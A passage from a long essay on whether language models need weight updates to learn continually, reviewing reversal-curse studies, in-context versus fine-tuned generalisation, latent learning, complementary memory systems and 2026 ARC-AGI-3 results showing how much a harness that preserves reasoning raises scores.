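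If the problem is that models learn to predict text in only one direction, training them in both should help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. On an artificial task with paired code names, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from 0% to 100%. With invented biographies, the models could give a person's full name from all the details 99% of the time, but never from a birth date alone. In the reversed text, the name comes after all the details, and the models seem to have linked it to the whole set rather than to each one.

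Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, also point to the training method. GLM, which learns by filling gaps using the words on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored zero.

These remedies may teach the model a second fact without teaching it that the two are the same. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words, and the models could then answer reversed questions. One scored 86% on the invented celebrities. But if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell to zero. The networks' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in one type of model a simple statistical classifier could not tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. The classifier would have missed a more complicated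 link, but the network appears to have stored the fact and its reverse separately.

### Recognising the same thing in two places

The direction of prediction explains why learning a fact doesn't help a network learn its reverse, but not why a network trained on thousands of facts in both directions fails to learn the general rule and apply it to the rest. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the network fails to link two representations of the same thing, which cognitive scientists call a binding problem. The network represents Teresa Quill in its early layers when it processes her name and in its late layers when it is about to produce it. If the two representations have little in common, what the network learns about one doesn't carry over to the other.

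To test this, Wang and Sun replaced the ordinary name of each person or thing with a single unique symbol. Standard transformers then learned the rule, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that gives 1 for ranking the right answer first, 1/2 for second, and so on. When each person or thing instead had a two-part name that shared its first or last part with other names, as people's names do, accuracy dropped to 0.0%.

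Shared parts cause a second difficulty. Let a and b be a network's representations of two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce one step earlier. If L is the error and η the size of the training step, the change in a is

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term moves a in the direction that reduces a's error. The second moves a in the direction that reduces b's error, by an amount that depends on how much the two patterns overlap. For example, if the firm also employs a Teresa Quinn, training on a fact about her will slightly change what the model has stored about Teresa Quill.

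Wang and Sun built a network that predicts representations of concepts instead of words and has special layers to keep similar names apart. It learned to reverse the facts they tested it on without seeing those facts reversed in training. They acknowledge that the design depends on human help, because someone has to tell it where in the network the concepts are, and it assumes that every name belongs to exactly one thing. Their result shows that the reversal curse comes from a particular way of building and training networks, and is not inevitable when facts are stored in weights. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a 50% success rate in an ordinary model with a billion weights by changing only the training data.

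### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning on more kinds of inference than reversal alone, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then checked which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability. Most of the facts used nonsense words, so they could not have been in the model's earlier training data.

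The simplest set had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model then had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Another set contained syllogisms. Given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to pick "all troff are yomp" from six statements. The largest set described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The categories were related as they are in the real world but had invented names, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals, so a property of all abmes also applied to gruds. The experimenters put only an eighth of these articles in the prompt because the model performed worse with longer prompts.

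| Test | Fine-tuning | Documents in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts about invented celebrities | Almost zero | Almost perfect | About as good as the prompt |
| Reversed comparisons in nonsense words | Weaker | Somewhat better | Better still |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Reversals within the large set | Above chance | Clearly better | Clearly better than plain fine-tuning |
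| Categories with only one known fact | Poor | Hardly better | Still difficult |

On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model scored worse than guessing because it tended to choose names it had learned to produce as answers, whatever the question. Its partial success with syllogisms may come from word association, since a model trained on many examples of "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" might assign a high probability to "all X include Z" without using any logic. Word association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism.

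The advantage of the prompt has several exceptions. Fine-tuning did support some reversals within the large set, probably because other facts pointed to the same conclusion. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles, and also that eagles have wings, can use the wings as further evidence that eagles are birds. When the documents gave only a new category's parent, the prompt hardly helped. A smaller version of Gemini did worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. When the experimenters replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, performance from the prompt fell considerably, so the nonsense words may have made the comparison harder for in-context learning.

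Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. With more examples, fine-tuning improved steadily but prompting hardly changed. This preliminary experiment suggests that the case for learning in the weights may be stronger for procedures with plenty of examples than for individual facts.

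The last column of the table shows the results of using in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. The researchers prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to work out what each document implied in combination with all the others. They then fine-tuned the model on the original documents plus these inferences. On the large set, this often worked better than even putting the documents in the prompt. The added text contained no new facts about the made-up world, so the gain is an example of Lombrozo's learning by thinking.

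### Latent learning

The reversal curse may be a special case of a wider limitation. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) defines latent learning as learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but might be useful for a future one, and argues that neural networks mostly lack this ability. In the 1920s the psychologist Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze, and Edward Tolman later developed the idea that they were learning things they had no use for yet. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but when they were hungry or thirsty on a later visit, they went straight to the right place.

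Let x be an experience, such as a document, and t the task a network performs on it during training. Let t′ be another task that could be performed on x, and that the network has learned to perform on other documents. The claim is only that training on x with task t does not generally let the network perform t′ on x later, when x is no longer in its context. For the document "Plato taught Aristotle", there are four cases.

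| Question | Document in the prompt | Document seen only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The researchers trained networks from scratch on four kinds of task. In one, the network learned 4,096 codebooks, each assigning codes to 40 symbols. For example, codebook 17 might turn a into 9, b into 4 and c into 7. The training data included the full codebook and exercises in encoding messages, but the exercises without the codebook never used c. Afterwards the network could recite the codebook, including the entry for c, and could encode new messages made of a and b from memory. It could also encode c if the codebook was in the prompt, but it almost always failed to encode c from memory.

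The second task tested reversals. The network trained on 20,000 facts and on the reverse of all but 200, and could not produce the 200 missing reversals. The third task used a larger version of the set with gruds and abmes. In the fourth, which most resembled Tolman's rat experiments, an agent learned to find 15 objects in each maze and passed five others many times without ever having to go to them. Later it had to find those five.

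To address these failures, Lampinen and colleagues gave the networks a memory that placed at least one relevant earlier document or episode in the context, usually among several irrelevant ones. The networks then did very well on the codebook and reversal tests they had failed before. Neither irrelevant documents alone nor training on more text at a time helped. In the mazes, memory clearly improved performance, but the agents still did much worse on the five neglected objects than on the others. The improvement on the large set of facts was small.

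A major limitation of these results is that the experimenters made sure the memory, an "oracle", returned something relevant. In one version of the maze task, it returned only episodes that began near the agent's current position. Gick and Holyoak's students often failed to think of the fortress story even though they remembered it well, and an oracle removes that difficulty. A real system would have to find the right document among thousands without knowing in advance what made it relevant.

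The networks also had to learn how to use a memory. When the training data never put a fact and its reverse in the same document, retrieval raised accuracy on missing reversals only to about 12%. Ordinary web text may provide this practice, since writers often state a fact one way and then refer back to it in another. That would explain why large language models can easily reverse a sentence in the prompt. It also fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a prompt triggers a procedure the model learned in training.

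### Reasoning from what is in the weights

The networks in the codebook test had to answer immediately. A model that could write first might recite the codebook and then use it, which would put the information in context without any outside memory. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026). They fine-tuned the model on two sets of invented facts. Then, using only questions about the first set, they trained it to write out what it remembered and reason from it, rewarding correct answers.

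On syllogisms from the first set, this model did about as well as one with all the facts in its prompt. It did almost as well on the second set, so it had learned a way of using its knowledge that also worked on facts it had not practised on. Adding inferences to the training data helped with the facts for which the researchers had written out inferences, but for the other facts it gave no measurable improvement over plain fine-tuning.

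Pure reversals, where no other fact leads indirectly to the answer, remained difficult. The model could propose names, recall what it knew about each and check for a match, which is the search through the 50 depot managers done in writing. This worked much better than chance, but the model often made mistakes when checking and did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt. So as late as April 2026, extra reasoning had narrowed the gap between learning in the weights and learning in context but had not closed it.

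### Two kinds of memory in the brain

Pairing a trained network with a store of individual experiences resembles complementary learning systems, a theory of human memory that James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995. McClelland also worked on both studies led by Lampinen. As *Episodic looking* (2026) summarises the theory, the brain's hippocampus quickly records individual episodes, while the neocortex gradually learns regularities across many of them.

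The original argument for having two systems was that they prevent catastrophic forgetting. If a fast system holds a new episode and replays it from time to time, the slow system can absorb it gradually alongside everything else. The episodes then serve mainly as training material for the slow system. *GENESIS* (2025), which presents a model of the two kinds of memory, criticises most earlier models for assuming that the fast system influences the slow one but not the reverse.

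*Latent learning* gives another reason for keeping episodes. A person who can recall the original experience can use it to answer a question that nobody had in mind at the time. Some biological evidence supports this. In a 1968 experiment, rats with damage to the hippocampus showed no latent learning. Later studies found that some forms of it survive such damage, so the hippocampus cannot fully explain latent learning.

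Complementary learning systems theory supports having a fast store of specific experiences as well as a slow store of general knowledge, but it does not determine whether an artificial fast store should be a text file or a second set of weights. In the brain, the hippocampus is the fast store and the neocortex is the slow one. The hippocampus stores memories by changing connections between cells, so both systems learn in something like weights. Comparing the hippocampus to a model's notes and the neocortex to its weights therefore does not show that notes are enough.

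### People and models learning the same items

All these comparisons are between ways of using a model. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, also tested people on the same material. Participants learned an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. They saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, always with the two names in the same order, and marked each as true or false. If Lincoln ranked just above Einstein, they might see "Lincoln is better than Einstein" and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein", but never "Einstein is worse than Lincoln". The test included statements with the names reversed and statements about people further apart in the ranking.

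The researchers recruited 72 people and analysed results from the 54 who had learned the original statements reliably. They fine-tuned three models with about 70 billion weights each on the same statements, using low-rank adaptation. People scored 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, the expected order, and 86% when it put Presley above Einstein. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. The models remembered the original statements perfectly, better than the people did, but did no better than chance when the names were in reverse order.

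When the statements were in the prompt, the models learned faster than people and did better than they had after fine-tuning. They still did worse than people overall, and an implausible ranking affected them more than it affected people. So learning from context isn't necessarily as flexible as human learning either.

How people used the statements seems to explain much of the difference. More than half said they had ranked all five while still learning, although nobody had told them to. During the test, those who used a ranking scored about ten points higher than the others and answered faster. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models the finished ranking in its prompt, it answered almost perfectly, so it could use a good summary but had not made one itself.

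The comparison somewhat favours people, since it leaves out the quarter who failed to learn the statements. Only twenty arithmetic questions separated learning from testing, so some participants may have kept the ranking in mind, and the experiment provides little evidence about long-term memory. More usefully, it found that the successful learners reorganised the material as they learned it, which plain fine-tuning does not do.

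### What follows for premise 4

Premise 4 does not hold for every way of changing the weights. If the scaffolding firm trained its assistant every night on the day's raw records, the assistant would get better at predicting how such records continue. But if the records always named the customer before the foreman, it might still be unable to say which customer had complained about a certain foreman. With a searchable file of the same records, it could answer if the search found the right page.

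Learning in the weights works better under other conditions. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), three 7-billion-weight models answered questions that required combining several facts, including over 10,000 about events of 2024. Further training on plain text helped only a little, but supervised fine-tuning, which normally uses questions paired with answers, gave the highest accuracy overall, ahead of retrieval. A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning resembles the test and training on plain text does not.

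The weights may also have an advantage when there are too many facts to reason about at once. Wang and Sun gave their redesigned network arithmetic problems with between 400 and 6,500 facts, such as one quantity being the sum of two others. The network stored the facts in its weights and beat OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts and could reason at length. Its lead grew with problem size. Standard transformers that stored the facts in their weights failed completely, so the advantage depended on a design made for this type of problem.

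A defender of premise 4 can therefore reasonably reply that some ways of changing the weights work well and that the failures come from crude methods, but this changes what the premise claims. In the study of nonsense facts, the best training data came from a model that had first read the documents in its context and worked out what followed from them. Self-distillation relies on the same ability, since it trains a model to give the same answers without a document that it gave with the document in context. In both cases, training stores in the weights inferences that the model first drew in context, so premise 4 depends partly on the kind of learning that premise 3 calls inadequate.

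## Learning unfamiliar rules during a test: the ARC-AGI results

In most of the experiments so far, the model got the facts it needed from its training data or its prompt, whereas a new clerk often has to find them out. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are closer to the clerk's situation, because the solver has to discover each task's rule during the test. Researchers have attempted them with systems that change their weights on the test problem and with systems that do not, so the results bear on premises 3 and 4.

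### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the benchmarks, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. With enough practice data or hand-written rules, a developer can bring a program to almost any level of skill at Go, but the program may still be unable to learn anything else quickly. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two clerks who have never seen a payroll learn to run one equally well, but one needs three worked examples and the other needs three hundred, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

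Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmarks and runs a yearly competition. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) extends the definition to artificial general intelligence, the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The definition doesn't require a learner to change its weights. A system that updates its weights and one that writes notes count as equally intelligent if they need the same amount of experience to learn the same skills.

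### The three benchmarks

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver gets a few pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grids might contain green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. The second grids are the same, except that the inside of every closed outline is yellow. The solver has to notice that outlines with a gap are not filled. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside.

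ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but combines several steps or rules in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In a game code-named cd82, for example, one action turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner, by turning the container the right way before dipping it. Winning a level starts the next one, which often has new objects and a new way to win.

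The foundation has published 25 of the 135 games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed on their first encounter.

### Models that answer without adapting

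For years, larger language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that the latest base models as of March 2026 "still perform poorly on ARC-AGI-1".

The foundation uses "base" more loosely than usual, for any model that does not adapt at test time, and it counts long written reasoning as adaptation. GPT-4o had been through post-training, so it was not a base model in the strict sense. The models failed when they answered more or less at once, so these scores don't show what a fixed-weight model can do when it has room to reason.

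### Test-time training

The first method to do well on ARC-AGI-1 with a language model changed the model's weights during the test. This method, called test-time training, works roughly as follows for a puzzle with three solved examples.

1. The program makes practice puzzles out of the examples. It hides the answer to the first example and presents the other two as solved, and then does the same for the second and the third. This gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
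2. It makes varied copies by rotating and mirroring the grids and by exchanging colours. A square grid has eight orientations, so three practice puzzles become 24, and ten different exchanges of colours turn those into 240.
3. It trains the model on these copies for a small number of steps.
4. The model answers the real puzzle.
5. The program discards the changes to the weights and starts the next puzzle with the original model.

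*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) uses low-rank adaptation for the third step, training a small, separate correction for each puzzle that is easy to discard. The varied copies can also help with the fourth step. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) uses the copies both to produce answers and to choose between those answers. Its title refers to multiplying the probabilities that a model gives an answer across different versions of the puzzle, since a right answer should look right in all of them. An answer with a probability of 0.5 in each of three versions scores 0.125, and beats one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which scores 0.081.

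An entry using test-time training scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the foundation's 2024 competition. The winning 2025 entry on ARC-AGI-2 also used the method and scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the 24% came from training during the test, because the team also prepared a large set of artificial puzzles beforehand. NVIDIA, whose researchers built the entry, describes the strategy as moving the complex reasoning into that preparation so that a small model could run quickly in the competition.

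Other systems solve some of the puzzles by training on the test material, with little or no training beforehand. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights that starts out random for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a researcher writing as mvakde, describes a small transformer trained from scratch on many puzzles at once. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles, but only 20% when trained on each puzzle separately.

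These results give premise 4 some support, since brief changes to the weights clearly helped models apply a rule they had just met, but the changes helped as a temporary measure. When *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* used one set of weight changes for all the puzzles instead of a separate set for each, performance on ARC got worse, although the same approach improved performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Mvakde's network did benefit from learning the puzzles together, probably because it had no earlier training and needed the other puzzles to learn what a grid or an object is. A pre-trained model has less to gain from this, and the rule for one puzzle doesn't help with the next.

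Models with fixed weights then overtook these systems. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. These scores show that a system can do very well on both benchmarks without test-time training, but not that test-time training is inferior given the same computing resources, because these models are much larger than anything that fits on the hardware the competition allows.

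### How ARC-AGI-3 compares actions

In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to collect evidence by acting, whereas a static puzzle provides it all at the start. The foundation measures learning by how many actions the player needs, which penalises blind trial and error. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them without penalty. In an early trial competition in 2025, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58%.

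If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts for a third of the total and the first for a fifteenth. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

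A system that finished every level but took twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, so a low score can reflect taking too many actions as well as failing levels. The baseline is also demanding, because it is roughly the median for people who finished the level and excludes those who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the public game records that the average human tester would score 48%.

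### Early failures

At the launch in March 2026, the foundation tested four leading models on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50%, and the others scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The foundation deliberately kept the conditions plain. It told each model in a short prompt that it was playing a game and should win, and gave it no tools. The model could pass information to its next turn only by writing it in its reply.

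Two newer models did no better that spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs to explain why. Most often, a model identified what an action did but failed to work out from it how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern.

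Bad analogies caused other failures. The models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and wasted actions on moves that would make sense only in those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and carried over a whole set of rules because the two games looked alike. Holyoak and Koh's account of human memory would predict this kind of mistake, because a game that looks like Breakout brings Breakout to mind whether or not it works the same way. These early results support premise 2 in an unexpected way, since the models had plenty of analogies but struggled to check them and give up the wrong ones.

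Models sometimes kept a wrong theory because it had worked once. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that won a first level on a theory of "pushable boxes" and lost the second by relying on it. At the end of each level, the player has to decide which of its beliefs are rules of the game and which were true only of that level. The scaffolding firm's clerk has the same problem when a new customer arrives and she has to decide whether the last customer's terms were the firm's normal ones.

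### What the harness kept

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI's researchers found Sol's result puzzling because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's low score to the foundation's harness.

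Sol reasons privately before each reply. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so on the next turn the model could read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, and had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold only about forty grids, and a long game soon exceeds that.

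OpenAI changed both settings. The private reasoning stayed in the conversation, and when the history grew too long, the model replaced it with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. With the same weights, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The experiment is limited as evidence because OpenAI tested its own model, used only the easier public games and reported the two changes together, which leaves the effect of each unclear. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's answer that a standard setup, without special settings for each company, keeps comparisons fair. Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. ARC Prize wanted to know whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, and OpenAI wanted to know how well the model plays in the conditions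 it was built for.

The foundation soon began to report both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the semi-private games. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table lists the main 2026 results in order.

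| Month | Model | Games | What the harness kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Visible replies | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Past moves and brief notes, until cut off | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Past moves and brief notes, until cut off | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Private reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes the model chose to keep | 62.7% |
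| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Private reasoning and summaries | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | Private reasoning and summaries | 100% |

The two September scores are the best for each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. With the provider's harness at that setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's foundation had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

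More reasoning did not make up for the missing history. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, whereas with the provider's harness it never scored below 96.7%. The 96.7% came from the setting labelled "none". If that label means the model did little or no private reasoning, those runs had little of it to preserve, and much of the benefit must have come from keeping a longer record of the game. ARC Prize did not test the effects of preserving reasoning and keeping a longer record separately.

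Astra's notes were good. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it had planned. In a separate trial with a harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game, first to find a path, then to handle guards and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. But Astra did much worse with only the notes it chose to keep than with its full reasoning available. This resembles Patel's complaint that a summary leaves out the reason for an improvement, though the remedy here was to keep a fuller record in the context window, without changing the weights.

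The gap remained in later models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with its provider's harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5% respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

### Systems that learn through files

Several groups built harnesses that give the learning more structure. One, called Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing the models' weights. When a game scored below 80%, they reran it with the stronger model and kept the better result, which inflates the figure somewhat.

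A harness like this may contain a good deal of human insight about the games, which can make the scores misleading. The foundation tested a harness that researchers had developed on three public games. Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% with this harness on one variant of another public game, but stayed at 0% on a different one. This objection applies less to the provider's harness in the September test, because it only manages the conversation, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products.

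The competition is a stricter test because entries run on hidden games, without internet access and with limited computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system used an open model from the Qwen family, compressed to fit on one graphics card, and had nine hours for the whole test. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, which remain available after the context window fills up and restarts.

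The system's weights were not trained on the test games, so everything it learned about a game was in its context and files. It still depended on earlier training. In one submission, Frieder replaced the model's weights during the test, after six hours, with a version that had been through reinforcement learning. The new weights held nothing learned from the test.

### What the games show about the argument

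The best evidence is the comparison between Astra's two harnesses, because the model and the games were the same. The runs differed in how much of its own earlier play and reasoning the model could use, and having more of it raised the score by about 36 points. Learning during the task therefore mattered a great deal in these games, and a model could not rely only on what it knew at release.

The same result counts against premise 3, at least for tasks of this length. Astra learned games with unknown rules and goals in fewer actions than most of the human players who succeeded. It kept what it had learned from one level to the next as text or stored reasoning, and needed no lasting or temporary changes to its weights. This is a clear counterexample to the broad reading of "pre-training alone", which holds that no fixed-weight model can cope with what is new. The result doesn't affect the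 narrow claim about models that have had no further training and answer without reasoning, which may well be true.

Nobody ran Astra with test-time training on the same games, so it is unknown whether changing the weights would have helped, though its score of 99.9% left almost no room for improvement. Training on each game while playing it could still be worthwhile for a smaller model, or for one that has to keep its own notes.

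The games are also much simpler than most work. Half of the successful human attempts took 8.1 minutes or less. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, so a player who has confirmed a rule once can rely on it. Each level has a fixed goal, and the game clearly signals when the player has reached it. ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". At the scaffolding firm, by contrast, a foreman reports dates correctly on most days but not all, and nobody tells the assistant that an invoice was wrong until the customer complains.

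The design of ARC-AGI-3 also gives players little reason to remember anything from one game to the next. The designers treated two games as too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. A clerk, by contrast, would lose a lot by forgetting each customer, so success at these games does not settle whether notes are enough for learning that builds up over months or years.

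### Training on similar puzzles

High scores would also mean less if the tasks were not new to the models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this happened with the two older benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, almost any puzzle in the private set will closely resemble one from training. The model then needs little adaptation, and its success is weak evidence that it can draw far analogies.

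The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour. But the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches the benchmark's colour code. This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on some kind of ARC material, but weaker evidence that it had trained on millions of similar puzzles, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and the model could have learned the code from text about them.

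Mvakde reaches a similar conclusion from the pattern of scores. Models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, which would be strange if they had learned to reason in general. However, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people ten times as long, so even models that had learned to do so would be expected to score lower. Mvakde also points out that models without reasoning still scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2 while reasoning models improved, and attributes the improvement to artificial puzzles in post-training. That may be right, but better reasoning would produce the same pattern.

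The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to explain in this way. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, although developers had half a year before September to make practice games of their own. Such practice might teach a model how to explore and what sorts of rules to expect, but it would not reveal the rules of a particular hidden game. If Astra had simply recognised the games from training, removing its earlier reasoning should have lowered its score by far less than 36 points.

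*Continual-ARC* (2026) reports a small test on new games. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the games for the same software, designing each to differ from the 25 public ones. Moonshot's model Kimi solved 27% of the levels in 25 of the new games and 33% in the public games, a difference of about one standard error. So Kimi shows no clear advantage on games it could have met in training. This evidence is limited because Kimi plays both sets poorly, several of the new games are versions of well-known puzzles, and no person has played the new games to establish how hard they are.

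### The part played by earlier training

The harness explains only part of the rise during 2026. OpenAI's best score with the foundation's own harness went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, when the company released a new model. Training before release must account for most of that increase. OpenAI has not published how much came from larger or better pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning is a plausible source of the habits that the failed runs lacked, such as testing a theory before acting on it.

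The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models do well in domains that their base model knows enough about and that give exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. A game gives such feedback every time a level ends. Developers can therefore train models with rewards on games, mathematics and programming much more easily than on judging which irregularities in an account deserve a phone call. A fixed-weight model may have had little practice at learning from context in that sort of work, and might do it less well than Astra did in the games.

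So although Astra's weights did not change during the test, its ability to learn there depended on its earlier training. In Li and Webb's small-scale experiments, networks could likewise apply a rule to new words only after sufficiently varied training. If the same holds for large models, a developer could improve a model's learning during use by training it on a wider range of unfamiliar tasks before release, without changing its weights afterwards.

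## The argument that context and notes cannot replace changing the weights

Premise 3, that context and notes cannot make up for fixed weights, could be false for an ARC-AGI-3 game, which lasts a few minutes, but true for a profession, which a person may take twenty years to master. In 2026, Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and how the brain learns, defended a version of the premise for the longer time span. He doesn't conclude that language models are stupid, or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

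### Information and knowledge

Byrnes distinguishes information from knowledge. Information keeps a learner up to date, for example about the yard manager's retirement. Knowledge gives it new ways to understand a subject and act in it, like the judgement that lets an experienced clerk notice that an account is heading for a dispute. He thinks people who discuss language models usually treat continual learning as a way to deal with lost information, and so propose longer context windows and better notes.

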